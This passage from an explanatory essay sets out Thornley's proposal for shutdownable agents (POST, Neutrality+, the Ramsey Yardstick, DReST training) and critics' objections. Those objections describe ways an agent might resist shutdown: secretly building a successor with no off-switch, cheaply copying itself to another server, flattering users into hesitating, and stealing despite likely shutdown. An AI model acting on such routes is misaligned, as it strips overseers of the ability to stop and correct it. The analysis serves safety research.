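The proof starts by writing X as *p*₁X₁ + *p*₂X₂ + … + *p*ₙXₙ, where X₁ is X conditional on the shortest possible length, X₂ is X conditional on the next shortest, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of those lengths. Y is written in the same way, with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. Because X₁, X₂ and the rest all have different lengths, the lottery version of POST implies that the agent has no preference between any of them. Swapping X for Y changes their probabilities from *p* to *q*, and makes the outcome worse at one or more lengths and better at none. The premise about bribes covers swaps of this kind, and it implies that the agent prefers X.

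Francis and Gustafsson argue that even agents with incomplete preferences should satisfy *Stochastic Dominance*, which requires an agent to prefer a lottery that gives it the same chances of outcomes it likes better. This agrees with Neutrality when both lotteries give each length the same probability and one has better outcomes. When the probabilities differ, as they do when an agent resists shutdown, Stochastic Dominance no longer ranks the lotteries, so the argument has to rely on the premise about bribes.

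Thornley stated an earlier form of the condition in a 2024 post, where the agent has a numerical utility at each timestep. A lottery *timestep-dominates* another if its expected total utility is at least as high conditional on shutdown at each timestep, and higher conditional on shutdown at some timestep. Under the *Timestep Dominance Principle*, the agent prefers the dominating lottery.

Neutrality differs in two ways. First, it uses whatever preferences the agent has at each length, so the agent doesn't have to maximise an expected sum. (A 2024 footnote already allowed for this, and also required both lotteries to give positive probability to the same shutdown times.) The larger change is in how Thornley supports the condition. In 2024 it was a second principle, which developers would train alongside POST. Thornley argued that POST would make this training easier, and cited Sami Petersen's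 proof that a general version of the principle follows from POST and a dominance principle for groups of outcomes that the agent can compare. In the later paper, the argument centres on a derivation from the lottery version of POST, with the premise about bribes in place of Petersen's dominance principle.

### The paperclip example

Thornley illustrates the result with the agent that cares only about paperclips. It realises that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep and two more at the second in the unlikely event that it is still running. If it resists, it spends the first timestep resisting and makes no paperclips then, but it will probably still be running at the second.

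| Action | If shutdown comes at timestep 2 | If shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options within each column. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, allowing it gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. If shutdown comes at timestep 3, allowing it gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both columns, so the neutral agent always allows it.

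The agent's goal is just as bad as before, and it correctly predicts that resisting would probably work. The neutral agent would still allow shutdown however few paperclips it would lose by resisting, even if losing a hundredth of a paperclip raised its chance of survival to 99.9%.

### When resistance has a cost

To generalise from the example, Thornley needs the *costly-resistance condition*. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that satisfies the three clauses of Neutrality. That is, the two are same-length lotteries, and allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at one or more.

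Neutrality covers choices between two options, so longer menus need a further rule. Thornley uses *Maximality*, which says that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among all those that remain. For any way of resisting shutdown, the costly-resistance condition implies that some way of allowing it is better in the required sense. By Neutrality, the agent prefers that way of allowing shutdown, so by Maximality it will not choose to resist, whatever other options are available.

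Thornley thinks the condition holds almost everywhere, because resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power. The agent could almost always spend those resources on its goal instead and do better at some trajectory length without doing worse at any other. Provoking shutdown uses resources too, so a parallel argument implies that a neutral agent won't try to get people to press the button.

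An agent may be able to resist shutdown in some ways without sacrificing anything. A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post imagines a very persuasive model that can finish a sentence in two ways. Both make equal progress on its task, but one also leaves the user a little more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replies that the agent would have no preference between them, so it would not reliably choose the manipulative ending, and over many such choices it would be as free to hasten shutdown as to delay it. He also suggests that people could arrange for resistance to require at least a small sacrifice.

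That reply shows that the agent wouldn't be trying to stay on, but not that the effects would cancel out. Maximality doesn't determine how likely the agent is to choose each remaining option, and there may be more ways to please a user than to displease one. An agent that picked evenly among ten equally good sentences, eight of which flattered the user, would use flattery 80% of the time. So the mix of options matters when resistance leaves the agent no worse off, even though the agent has no wish to survive. If each flattering sentence were even slightly worse for the agent, that would be enough to rule it out.

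### Is this faulty dominance reasoning?

A neutral agent reasons that allowing shutdown is better if shutdown comes early, and also better if it comes late, so it should allow shutdown. Decision theorists have long warned against arguments of this form when the choice itself affects which case comes about. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether the owner comes back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, they will wish they had kept the $10. It doesn't follow that they should refuse, because paying makes it much less likely that someone will smash the windshield.

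Thornley replies that Joyce's case depends on a preference that a POST-agent lacks. The owner should pay because they prefer being $10 poorer with an intact windshield to having the money and a smashed one. To be in the same position, the paperclip agent would have to prefer a longer life with two paperclips to a shorter life with one. It has no preference between those lives because they differ in length, so it loses nothing it cares about by ignoring the odds.

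Thorstad compares agents of this kind to a tax-dodger who reasons that they would rather keep the money whether or not they go to jail for not paying, and so doesn't pay. He makes the comparison while criticising Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* by penalising them for repeatedly choosing the same length. In Thorstad's example, an agent moves around a grid with two coins to collect. An episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. The trained agent collects as many coins as it can for whichever length it gets, but it picks between the two lengths at random. Adding coins that only the longer episode can reach makes the loss from sometimes choosing the shorter one as large as one likes.

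In that criticism, "neutrality" is a score, −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*), summed over the possible lengths *l*, and it is highest when the agent makes all lengths equally likely. Thornley's neutrality condition does not require equal chances. A neutral agent that is 99% likely to run for a long time does not have to change those odds, so the half-and-half loss in Thorstad's grid applies only where the agent can choose its length outright.

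The broader criticism still applies, because Thornley's neutral agent also ignores what it could do with more time. His reply to Joyce's case shows that the agent makes no mistake by its own preferences, but Thorstad objects that those preferences are bad for users, since a longer life is often worth having for the good the agent could do with it. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary idea. This loss of usefulness is hard to avoid entirely, because an agent that would give something up for more time whenever it could use that time well has a reason to resist people who want to cut it short.

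### Blocking shutdown by accident

A neutral agent can prevent shutdown without trying to. In one of Thornley's examples, the paperclip agent builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. The agent puts all its resources into making paperclips and none into resisting shutdown. No other plan would do better at any trajectory length, so if building there counts as resisting, the costly-resistance condition fails.

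Thornley points out that the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. He suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This ordinary safety measure works better here than it would against an agent trying to resist shutdown, because a neutral agent won't go looking for the remaining buttons. But the agent's preferences alone don't guarantee shutdown, which also depends on the layout of its surroundings.

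A critic in the comments on Thornley's 2024 post (apparently Ryan Greenblatt, judging by another reader's reply) doubts that such cases are always innocent. Hiding things from people is often useful for reasons unrelated to shutdown, and it also makes shutdown less likely. In the critic's example, an agent can build, openly or in secret, a successor that will pursue paperclips at all costs and has no shutdown button. Secrecy takes effort, but if the agent finishes the successor before anyone shuts the agent down, secrecy still gets it more paperclips, because people will fight the successor if they know about it. Building openly is then not better at every length, so neutrality doesn't rule out secrecy.

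Thornley answers that if the agent built a successor openly and nobody stopped it, this would suggest that people were willing to cooperate, which would be a good sign for paperclip production. The critic replies that it is very unclear why people would have failed to act in such an unlikely situation. The critic admits that the example is a worst case and its exact assumptions may be unrealistic, but argues that if the proposal's guarantee fails here, it probably fails in many other cases too.

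The later paper adds that building a dangerous successor is harder than it may seem. A neutral agent that copies itself produces another neutral agent. To make an equally capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to train one itself, and it would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Thornley also expects this one activity to be easier for people to watch for than every possible kind of resistance to shutdown.

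The critic considers whether developers could influence the agent's reasoning directly by committing to a small probability of leaving it running, whatever it does, and letting it do as it likes. An agent asking what would happen if nobody shut it down would then mostly be thinking about that case, in which secrecy gains nothing. The critic rejects the idea, partly because people who could make such a commitment, and get an AI to care about it, could use the same ability to solve safety problems more simply. But the idea shows that a neutral agent's behaviour can depend heavily on what it expects people to do in situations that almost never happen.

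### Survival as evidence of power

Thornley credits a more general form of the successor example to Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt. An agent that resists shutdown and survives may learn something from surviving. Suppose the paperclip agent would take its survival as a sign of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips at the second timestep instead of two.

| Action | If shutdown comes at timestep 2 | If shutdown comes at timestep 3 |
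|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 10 paperclips (90% chance) |

Allowing shutdown is now better in one column and worse in the other. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and under Maximality the agent may resist. Neutrality+ adds up the expected utilities across lengths and ignores their probabilities. If each paperclip counts equally at both lengths, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent would always resist.

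Thornley thinks such cases will rarely cause trouble, for several reasons. Surviving after *allowing* shutdown would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are happy to let the agent keep running. He expects agents to be less sure about people's attitudes than about their own power, so the evidence about people's attitudes should usually count for more. Both kinds of evidence should also matter less as the agent learns more about itself and people, while the disadvantage of resisting remains.

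He also argues that any resistance would be feeble. If surviving after a determined effort is a sign of power, surviving after hardly any effort is a stronger sign. He adds an option to resist with few resources, which gives 11 paperclips if the agent survives but only a 10.01% chance of survival, compared with 10% if it allows shutdown. The neutral agent prefers this to resisting with many resources because it does at least as well at each trajectory length and doesn't care about the lower chance of survival.

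This last argument depends on low-effort resistance usually failing. A neutral agent doesn't seek out methods that work, but it doesn't avoid them either. Copying a file to another server may take very little computing power and work very well. If that were the option that took the least effort, the agent could survive despite having no interest in survival. The argument is more reassuring about secrecy, since hiding normally takes extra effort, and people can respond to resistance they can see.

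Developers can also make resistance less appealing to the agent. Thornley suggests using up the agent's resources when it resists, training it to dislike resisting, and pledging to stop supporting or trading with agents that try. Even a weak and patchy dislike would help, since it only has to make resisting worse at some length without anything else making up for it. But a small disadvantage is sure to be enough only when resisting brings no advantage at any length. In the evidence cases, the disadvantage has to be large enough to outweigh what the agent thinks its survival would prove.

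### Whose beliefs count, and whether the rule generalises

The conditional comparisons need probabilities, and the critic asks where these come from. If they describe the real environment, the agent will often be unsure which option is better. If they are the agent's beliefs, developers can't see them. In the comments on the 2024 post, Thornley chooses the agent's beliefs. He argues that developers can be confident about the few that matter, because an agent needs them to do well in training. For example, a capable agent will know that resisting shutdown uses resources it could have spent on its goal.

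This is reasonable in ordinary situations, but it means that protection depends on what the agent believes at the time. An agent may resist shutdown if it wrongly thinks it would lose nothing by resisting, or that surviving would prove it powerful, even though someone with accurate beliefs could see that it would lose something. Anyone who can mislead the agent about these things can change its behaviour without changing its preferences.

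The critic mainly doubts that training can make the rule generalise well enough. An agent would have to learn the rule in simple environments and apply it in the real world, where it may have far more power and its overseers may not understand what it is doing. The rule also requires the agent to take seriously strange hypotheticals that it will never meet in training, such as one where it does something outrageous and nobody shuts it down. The critic asks why developers who could get a rule to generalise that far wouldn't train for honesty and rely on that instead.

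Thornley replies that POST is a simple rule, since any capable agent will already keep track of how long it expects to run. He expects agents to start with a rough habit of not giving things up to shift the time of shutdown, and to move to the exact principle if they later reflect on it. He also thinks training for POST avoids a problem with training for honesty. An agent rewarded for honest answers might learn to say what its trainers believe, and the trainers can't correct this when they are wrong themselves. If an agent learned some other rule in place of POST, its trainers could construct situations where the two rules lead to different choices and reward the right one.

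The contrast with honesty is a strong argument for POST, but Thornley applies it only to agents that are not already deceiving their trainers. He argues that an agent with no preference about its lifespan would have no reason to fake neutrality. The critic doubts that this is enough, because training could instil the right preferences early and then replace them with others that the agent hides. The critic also thinks POST is an unnatural thing for an AI to learn.

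Some experimental evidence suggests that the rule generalises. The blog version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that agents trained to choose at random between trajectory lengths were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in tests unlike their training. This supports the link between choosing at random and refusing to make that sacrifice, which the committee example shows is not automatic. It is weaker evidence about an agent that could take control from its overseers, the case that worries the critic most.

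## What developers fix in advance, and what it costs

A neutral agent won't give something up just to change how long it runs. But neutrality doesn't determine what the agent chooses when one option is better if it runs briefly and another is better if it runs for a long time. Much useful work involves such choices, because it takes effort now for a benefit that comes later.

Thornley illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance. The agent can choose *Exploit*, which earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, or *Invest*, which earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Either way, the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down before it can act again.

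| Action | Total if life is short (1% chance) | Total if life is long (99% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

Exploit is better in one column and Invest in the other, so Neutrality doesn't rank them. If nothing else gives the agent a preference, it will choose at random. The user would want it to invest, which earns $2.97 on average instead of $1.

### Adding up utilities across lengths

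Thornley closes this gap with Neutrality+, the stronger condition under which an agent adds up its utilities at each length and ignores how likely each length is. Write Xₗ for lottery X conditional on length *l*, and *u*ₗ for the agent's utility function over lives of that length. The two kinds of agent then score X as follows, summing over every possible length:

- An expected utility maximiser uses Σ *P*(*l* | X) × *u*ₗ(Xₗ).
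- A *neutral+* agent uses Σ *u*ₗ(Xₗ).

Each agent always chooses the option with the higher score. Neutrality+ applies when the options are same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. If each dollar counts equally at both lengths, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the neutral+ agent invests.

The neutral+ agent would also invest if the odds were reversed, with a 99% chance of a short life. Invest would then earn 3 cents on average and Exploit would still earn $1, so an expected utility maximiser would switch to Exploit. But the neutral+ agent's sums would still be 3 for Invest and 2 for Exploit.

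The condition "if each dollar counts equally" matters here. Thornley assumes that, among lives of any one length, the agent satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. POST allows this because it only forbids preferences *between* lengths. The axioms give the agent a utility function for each length, but they don't relate the functions' units to each other. Adding the utilities at this stage would be like adding a price in dollars to a price in yen without an exchange rate.

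### Setting the exchange rate

Thornley sets the rate with a method called the *Ramsey Yardstick*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Developers train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries, each of which gives even odds of a short and a long life. For example:

| Lottery | Short life (50%) | Long life (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $1 | $0 |
| Late | $0 | $1 |

Choosing Early over Late means gaining a dollar in the short life and losing one in the long life. If the agent is indifferent, the extra dollar must be worth the same to it in both. In general, for lives of lengths *l* and *m*,

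*u*ₗ(Xₗ) − *u*ₗ(Yₗ) = *u*ₘ(Xₘ) − *u*ₘ(Yₘ)

if and only if the agent is indifferent between ½Xₗ + ½Yₘ and ½Yₗ + ½Xₘ.

Developers first reward the agent for choosing at random between Early and Late. An agent with a preferential gap would also choose at random, so developers then train the agent to respond to any improvement or worsening. If Early pays $2 in the short life instead of $1, for example, the agent should choose it over Late every time. Thornley points out that there are few kinds of improvement to cover. For this agent, shifting probability between lengths doesn't make a lottery better or worse, so only the outcomes at each length matter.

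The size of the improvements also matters, although the paper doesn't discuss this. An agent trained only with $2 might still choose at random between Late and a version of Early that paid $1.01. It would then have a small gap where it should be indifferent, and its behaviour in close decisions would be unpredictable.

Thornley also proves that one pair of lotteries is enough to fix the rate between any two lengths, given two conditions that the derivation of Neutrality+ also needs. So developers can use one indifference to predict many other choices, and don't have to train the agent on every possible comparison. They can also test whether the theorem applies to the agent. If two pairs imply different rates, the agent violates at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and the developers can't rely on their predictions.

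### How Neutrality+ follows from Neutrality

The first of those conditions is *transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. The second requires that if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries with the same odds over lengths, it stays indifferent when someone mixes the same third lottery into both in the same proportion. Thornley expects competent agents to meet both conditions by default.

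The choice between Invest and Exploit shows how the proof works. Suppose again that a dollar is worth one unit of utility at either length.

1. Invest is worth 0 in a short life and 3 in a long one. Consider a slightly worse lottery, worth 0 and 2.8, that makes the two lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest, and the difference in odds doesn't affect this.
2. Now take 1.2 units from the long life and add them to the short one, so that the lottery is worth 1.2 and 1.6. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this transfer.
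3. Exploit is worth 1 at each length. The adjusted lottery is better at both, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Exploit.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

With more than two lengths, the proof repeats the transfer for one pair at a time. The condition on mixtures keeps the agent indifferent when the other lengths are present.

Oddly, this derivation gives the agent complete preferences over all same-length lotteries. If Thornley is right that agents in the outside world choose only between such lotteries, a neutral+ agent will have a complete ranking of the options it actually faces there. Its preferences remain incomplete only in the choices it faces in training between trajectories of different, guaranteed lengths, which is why he describes incompleteness as playing a vital but indirect role.

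This also changes how much the agent's choices depend on its starting state. When an agent has no preference between options, its choice can depend on what it already holds or on the order of offers. In a single choice between same-length lotteries, a neutral+ agent picks the one with the higher score regardless of what it holds, unless the scores are equal. Its behaviour depends instead on the exchange rates, which developers set before the agent starts work.

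### The scales as a fixed forecast

Suppose developers make utility in a short life count three times as much as utility in a long one. They could do this by training the agent to be indifferent between gaining $1 in the short life and gaining $3 in the long one. Exploit then scores 3 × 1 + 1 = 4, and Invest scores 3 × 0 + 3 = 3. The agent now chooses Exploit, even though the real chance of a short life is still 1%.

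An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice if it believed that the chance of a short life was 75%. The weights correspond to probabilities in this way in general:

| Weight on short life, relative to long | Exploit | Invest | Equivalent chance of a short life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Thornley explains that developers can use the scales to make the agent act as if it had any probability distribution over lengths, but they can't make it act as if its choices could change that distribution. In the first version of their paper on training such agents, Cullen and colleagues similarly say that the agent treats the distribution as fixed, though not necessarily uniform.

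The agent doesn't have to believe any of this. It can know exactly how likely shutdown is and how to prevent it, without using that knowledge when it compares options. Thornley considers this an advantage over plans to convince an agent that shutdown is impossible. Such a belief might be hard to instil, and the agent might later discover that it is false. The agent might also revise its other beliefs to fit, for example by inventing laws of physics under which nobody could switch it off.

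He also contrasts his design with Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference and a later proposal by Koen Holtman. Agents built on those designs act as if they will certainly keep running, so they make long-term investments even when they will almost certainly be shut down first. A neutral+ agent can give some weight to early shutdown, but it could make the same mistake if its developers chose the wrong weights or if circumstances changed afterwards.

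If operators tell a neutral+ agent that they will probably switch it off tonight, it will carry on with its long project unless the news changes what it expects to achieve at each trajectory length, because otherwise only the odds of each length have changed. This follows from the formula, though Thornley doesn't discuss it. A person in the agent's position would finish the small jobs and leave notes for a successor. To get the agent to do the same, operators would have to give it an instruction that it valued following at each length, and not just tell it when shutdown was likely.

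Equal weights are not a neutral default. If an agent might run for anywhere between 1 and 1,000 timesteps, equal weights make it act as if it had an even chance of running for more than 500. A length with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as the most likely length. Thornley notes that if there are infinitely many possible lengths, developers must fix the scales carefully for the method to work at all. They could do this by giving longer lengths smaller weights.

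One natural choice would be to shrink the weights by 1% per timestep, as if there were always a 1% chance of shutdown at the next step. For an agent whose utility is the sum of its earnings, this is the same as ordinary discounting, as long as its expected earnings at each timestep don't depend on how much longer it will run. A dollar earned 100 timesteps later than another would count for about 37% as much, so the scales determine how patient the agent is. In Thornley's earlier theorem, more patient agents would give up more to prevent shutdown, but a neutral+ agent can be patient about its projects without this giving it a reason to give up anything for more time.

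### The shutdown signal and the agent's other goals

Developers also decide what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the agent receiving a specific signal to shut itself down. Without such a definition, an agent that was neutral about its lifespan might also be careless about accidents.

His example is a litter-collecting robot at a busy road. The robot is certain that the shutdown signal will arrive at timestep 5, whatever it does. If it crosses now, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 unit of utility at each of the four timesteps before then, and a 50% chance that a car will disable it and it will earn nothing. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it earns nothing at the first timestep and 1 unit at each of the other three. Crossing has an expected utility of 2, and waiting has 3. Both actions lead to trajectories of the same length, because being disabled by a car does not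 count as shutdown. The robot can therefore prefer the action with the higher expected utility, so it waits.

The same definition could cause trouble in an emergency. Suppose the signal fails and an operator reaches for the power cable. If only the signal counts as shutdown, then pulling the cable is an accident, like being hit by a car, and the robot has a reason to prevent it. If the definition covers every loss of power, the robot won't resist the operator, but it also won't give up anything to keep its battery charged. Thornley's paper doesn't work through this trade-off. A sensible definition would cover every method authorised people might use to stop the agent and leave out ordinary breakdowns.

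Retraining raises a similar difficulty. If developers send the shutdown signal first and retrain the agent afterwards, the agent's trajectory ends before the retraining. If they try to change its goals while it is running, the change happens within a trajectory, and an agent that cares only about paperclips might use resources to avoid losing that goal. Neutrality only covers the time of shutdown, so it wouldn't stop the agent from resisting.

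The agent can have almost any preferences among trajectories of the same length. Thornley needs to exclude only preferences that would make resisting shutdown attractive for its own sake. This freedom is meant to make the design easier to achieve than full alignment, since an agent can allow shutdown without having good goals. It also means the design does not by itself make the agent do what its users want.

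Developers could also train the agent to dislike resisting shutdown, and they can use Neutrality+ to calculate how strong this aversion must be. In the earlier example, where the agent takes survival as evidence of power, resisting scores 10 paperclips and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4. If the agent dislikes resisting equally at both trajectory lengths, the aversion must be equivalent to losing more than 3 paperclips at each length to outweigh the difference of 6.

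Changing the scales could have the same effect. If a short life counted more than seven times as much as a long one, allowing shutdown would score more than 7 + 3 = 10, and the agent would no longer resist. So when Neutrality doesn't rank the options, the scales can affect safety as well as usefulness. But an agent with a weight of seven would be very impatient. In the choice between Exploit and Invest, it would invest only if the later payment were more than $8. An aversion to resisting would interfere less with the agent's ordinary work, if developers could train one that was strong and general enough.

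### Recklessness

A neutral agent will do things that are likely to get it switched off. In Thornley's example, a money-making agent can *Work* or *Steal*. Working earns $1 at the first timestep and carries a 1% chance of shutdown before the second. Stealing earns $2 but carries a 99% chance of shutdown. If the agent is still running at the second timestep, it earns another $100 either way.

| Action | Total if life is short | Total if life is long | Average total |
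|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (1% chance) | $101 (99% chance) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (99% chance) | $102 (1% chance) | $3 |

Stealing is better by a dollar in both cases, so the neutral agent always steals. No choice of scales can prevent this, because stealing scores higher for any positive weights. An agent that wanted its user to be as rich as possible on average would work instead.

The threat of shutdown therefore doesn't deter a neutral agent from misbehaving, but other penalties could deter a neutral+ agent. Suppose that anyone who catches it stealing shuts it down and takes a $5 fine from the user's account, and that it reaches the second timestep only if nobody catches it. Stealing is worth −$3 in a short life and $102 in a long one. With equal scales, stealing scores 99 and working scores 102. This calculation is an inference from Neutrality+, and the result depends on the scales,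 since a low enough weight on short lives would make stealing score higher than working.

Thornley has three replies to the original problem. First, any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people don't like. Second, the agent still lets people shut it down, which avoids the worse outcome of an agent that misbehaves and can't be stopped. Third, developers can then retrain it. If they teach it to care about breaking the law, so that stealing is worth 0 at the first timestep instead of 2, working becomes better at both lengths, so the agent works.

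Thornley's plan would make mistakes much less harmful. Many people who worry about advanced AI argue that developers must get its goals right on the first attempt, because an agent with bad goals will prevent a second. Under Thornley's plan, only POST has to be right on the first attempt, and developers can then correct the agent's other preferences as problems appear.

The third reply works well for a theft of $2, which someone is likely to notice and which can be repaid. It is much weaker if the agent's first mistake releases a pathogen or destroys a bank's records. Shutting the agent down afterwards doesn't undo the damage, and the prospect of shutdown gives a neutral agent no reason to avoid the act. Developers also can't remove every bad incentive by correcting one example at a time, because they would need to discover each kind of harm before it became serious. Correcting the agent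 this way is safest when it can do only limited damage between inspections.

### The performance lost by ignoring longer lives

Thorstad calls the performance that a design gives up for safety a *safety tax*. In the grid example described earlier, the tax on a POST-agent has no upper limit.

The standard measure of usefulness for these agents doesn't capture this loss. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed separate measures for usefulness and for neutrality. In the version that Cullen and colleagues use, usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in the length it has chosen:

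usefulness = Σ *P*(*l*) × (average coins collected at length *l*) / (most coins possible on average at length *l*)

In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short episode, but it can reach a coin worth 4 only by pressing a button that delays shutdown. An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin available for the episode's length collects 3 on average. An agent that always presses the button and takes the larger coin collects 4. Both have a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. If the larger coin were worth 1,000, they would collect 501 and 1,000 on average, and both would still have a usefulness of 1.

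Cullen and colleagues write that expected task score would better match the ordinary idea of usefulness, but that an agent could score well on it in this grid only by always choosing the longer trajectory. The agent would then have the preference that POST forbids. Their measure therefore tests whether the agent has learned the right preferences within each trajectory length. They say they have not yet tested usefulness in the ordinary sense, but plan to.

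There is no limit to how many coins an agent in the grid can lose, but there is a limit to the share it loses of what it could have had. An agent that is equally likely to choose either of two lengths, and does its best at each, will always get at least half. With ten equally likely lengths, the guarantee falls to a tenth. Outside the grid, where actions only change the odds, there is no such guarantee. In Work or Steal, the neutral agent earns about 3% of what it could have earned, and a larger later payment and a lower chance of survival after stealing could make this share arbitrarily small. Thorstad's objection therefore applies more strongly to the deployed agents than to those in the grid.

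Thornley answers that people who were certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying at each moment would still make long-term investments, as long as that chance was small. This is a good reason to think that neutral+ agents can plan, but it doesn't show how much they would lose by ignoring how their actions affect the time they have before shutdown.

Developers can reduce one of two possible sources of loss by choosing better scales. Scales that don't match the real odds of shutdown will make the agent too patient or too hasty. The other loss can arise when an action changes those odds, because the agent will ignore that effect under any scales, as it must if it is to allow shutdown.

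The operators can make up for some of this second loss by deciding how long the agent should run. They can press the delay button if the coins in the longer episode are worth having, and they can leave a productive agent on without requiring it to earn the extra time. This works less well in Work or Steal, where the agent's behaviour leads people to stop it. It also takes attention, and an operator who oversees thousands of agents may not notice which ones deserve longer. Thorstad thinks that whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown and why. The case for accepting it is strongest for agents that could do serious harm if they resisted, and weakest for those that people can easily stop by other means.

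### Who can change the settings

Training produces the scales, the definition of shutdown, the agent's goals and any aversion to resisting, so whoever trains the agent last can change them. This may not require much training. In their October 2026 update, Cullen and colleagues shifted the choices of four language models by training a small set of extra parameters on 2,048 prompts. Someone with access to a finished model could try to train away its neutrality, or could keep the neutrality and change the rest.

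A change to the scales would be especially easy to miss. Developers can test for POST by asking an agent to choose between a life that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. A POST-agent chooses at random whatever its exchange rates are, so this test gives the same result before and after someone alters them. But the altered agent might be far more patient than its developers intended, and in the evidence-of-power case it might resist shutdown where the original would have allowed it. To detect the change, developers would have to repeat the comparisons between Early and Late on the running version of the agent.

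Developers therefore have a good deal of control over a neutral+ agent, but they exercise most of it before the agent starts work. After that, they can't get it to hurry by telling it that shutdown is near, or to behave by threatening to switch it off. They can still stop it and retrain it, which is safe as long as the shutdown signal works, any harm done in the meantime is repairable, and nobody else can train the agent without their knowledge.

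## Training agents to choose at random between lengths, and what the tests found

A developer who wants a POST-agent has to train it both to choose at random between short and long trajectories and to do as well as it can in whichever it gets. An ordinary reward won't produce the random choice, because if the agent can get more reward in a long trajectory, it will learn to choose the long one every time. Penalising long trajectories would only teach it to prefer short ones, which could lead it to provoke its own shutdown.

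Thornley and colleagues designed a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST) to train agents to choose at random between trajectory lengths. The agent repeats the same task many times, and the more often it has already chosen a trajectory length, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again.

### How the reward works

Each attempt at the task is a *mini-episode*, and a series of attempts at the same task is a *meta-episode*. In the first experiments, the task was to collect coins in a *gridworld*, a small grid of squares that the agent crosses one step at a time. In mini-episode number *i*, the agent's reward for collecting a coin is

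reward = λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where:

- *c* is the value of the coin;
- *m* is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it has chosen;
- *k* is the number of lengths available;
- *N* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose this length;
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The fraction *c*/*m* is the reward before any discount. Because *c* is divided by *m*, a perfect short run and a perfect long run both earn 1, so neither length has a built-in advantage.

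The rest of the formula is the discount. Because λ is less than 1, each earlier choice of the same length multiplies the reward by λ. The term (*i* − 1)/*k* is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length by now if it had divided its choices evenly. Subtracting this term keeps the discount close to 1 for an agent that does divide them evenly, so its rewards don't shrink as the series goes on.

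Suppose there are two lengths and two mini-episodes, λ is 0.9, and the agent collects everything it can each time. In the first mini-episode it earns 1, whichever length it chooses. The second depends on what it did in the first:

| Choice in the second mini-episode | Exponent of λ | Reward | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as before | 1 − ½ = ½ | 0.949 | 1.949 |
| The other length | 0 − ½ = −½ | 1.054 | 2.054 |

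Switching earns about 0.105 more than repeating. The incentive to switch is much stronger in a long series. An agent that had chosen one length 63 times in a row would earn 0.036 for choosing it a 64th time, and 27.6 for choosing the other length.

### Why the agent must not know what it chose before

An agent that could remember its first choice would alternate, never choosing at random, and would earn 2.054 every time. If it always started with the long life, it would count as preferring the long life by Thornley's definition.

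The trainers therefore make the mini-episodes look identical to the agent, and they prevent it from seeing or remembering the lengths it chose earlier. It then has to use the same probabilities in every mini-episode. If it chooses the long life with probability *p*, it repeats itself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²:

| Probability of choosing the long life | Chance of a repeat | Expected total |
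|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.949 |
| 90% | 82% | 1.968 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.001 |

With two lengths, the agent is least likely to repeat a choice when it chooses each length half the time, so this earns it the most reward. Thornley and colleagues prove that, for any number of lengths and any series of more than one mini-episode, a strategy that earns the highest expected reward also collects as much as possible at each length and is equally likely to choose each length.

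The theorem describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find. The theorem also fails if the agent can tell the mini-episodes apart. For example, if successive mini-episodes started a minute apart and the agent could see a clock, it could choose the long life in even minutes and the short one in odd minutes. Developers who train agents in realistic software environments would need to remove such clues. The agent must not remember earlier mini-episodes, but it can remember what it has done in the current one, which it needs to do to make and follow a plan.

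### Two scores

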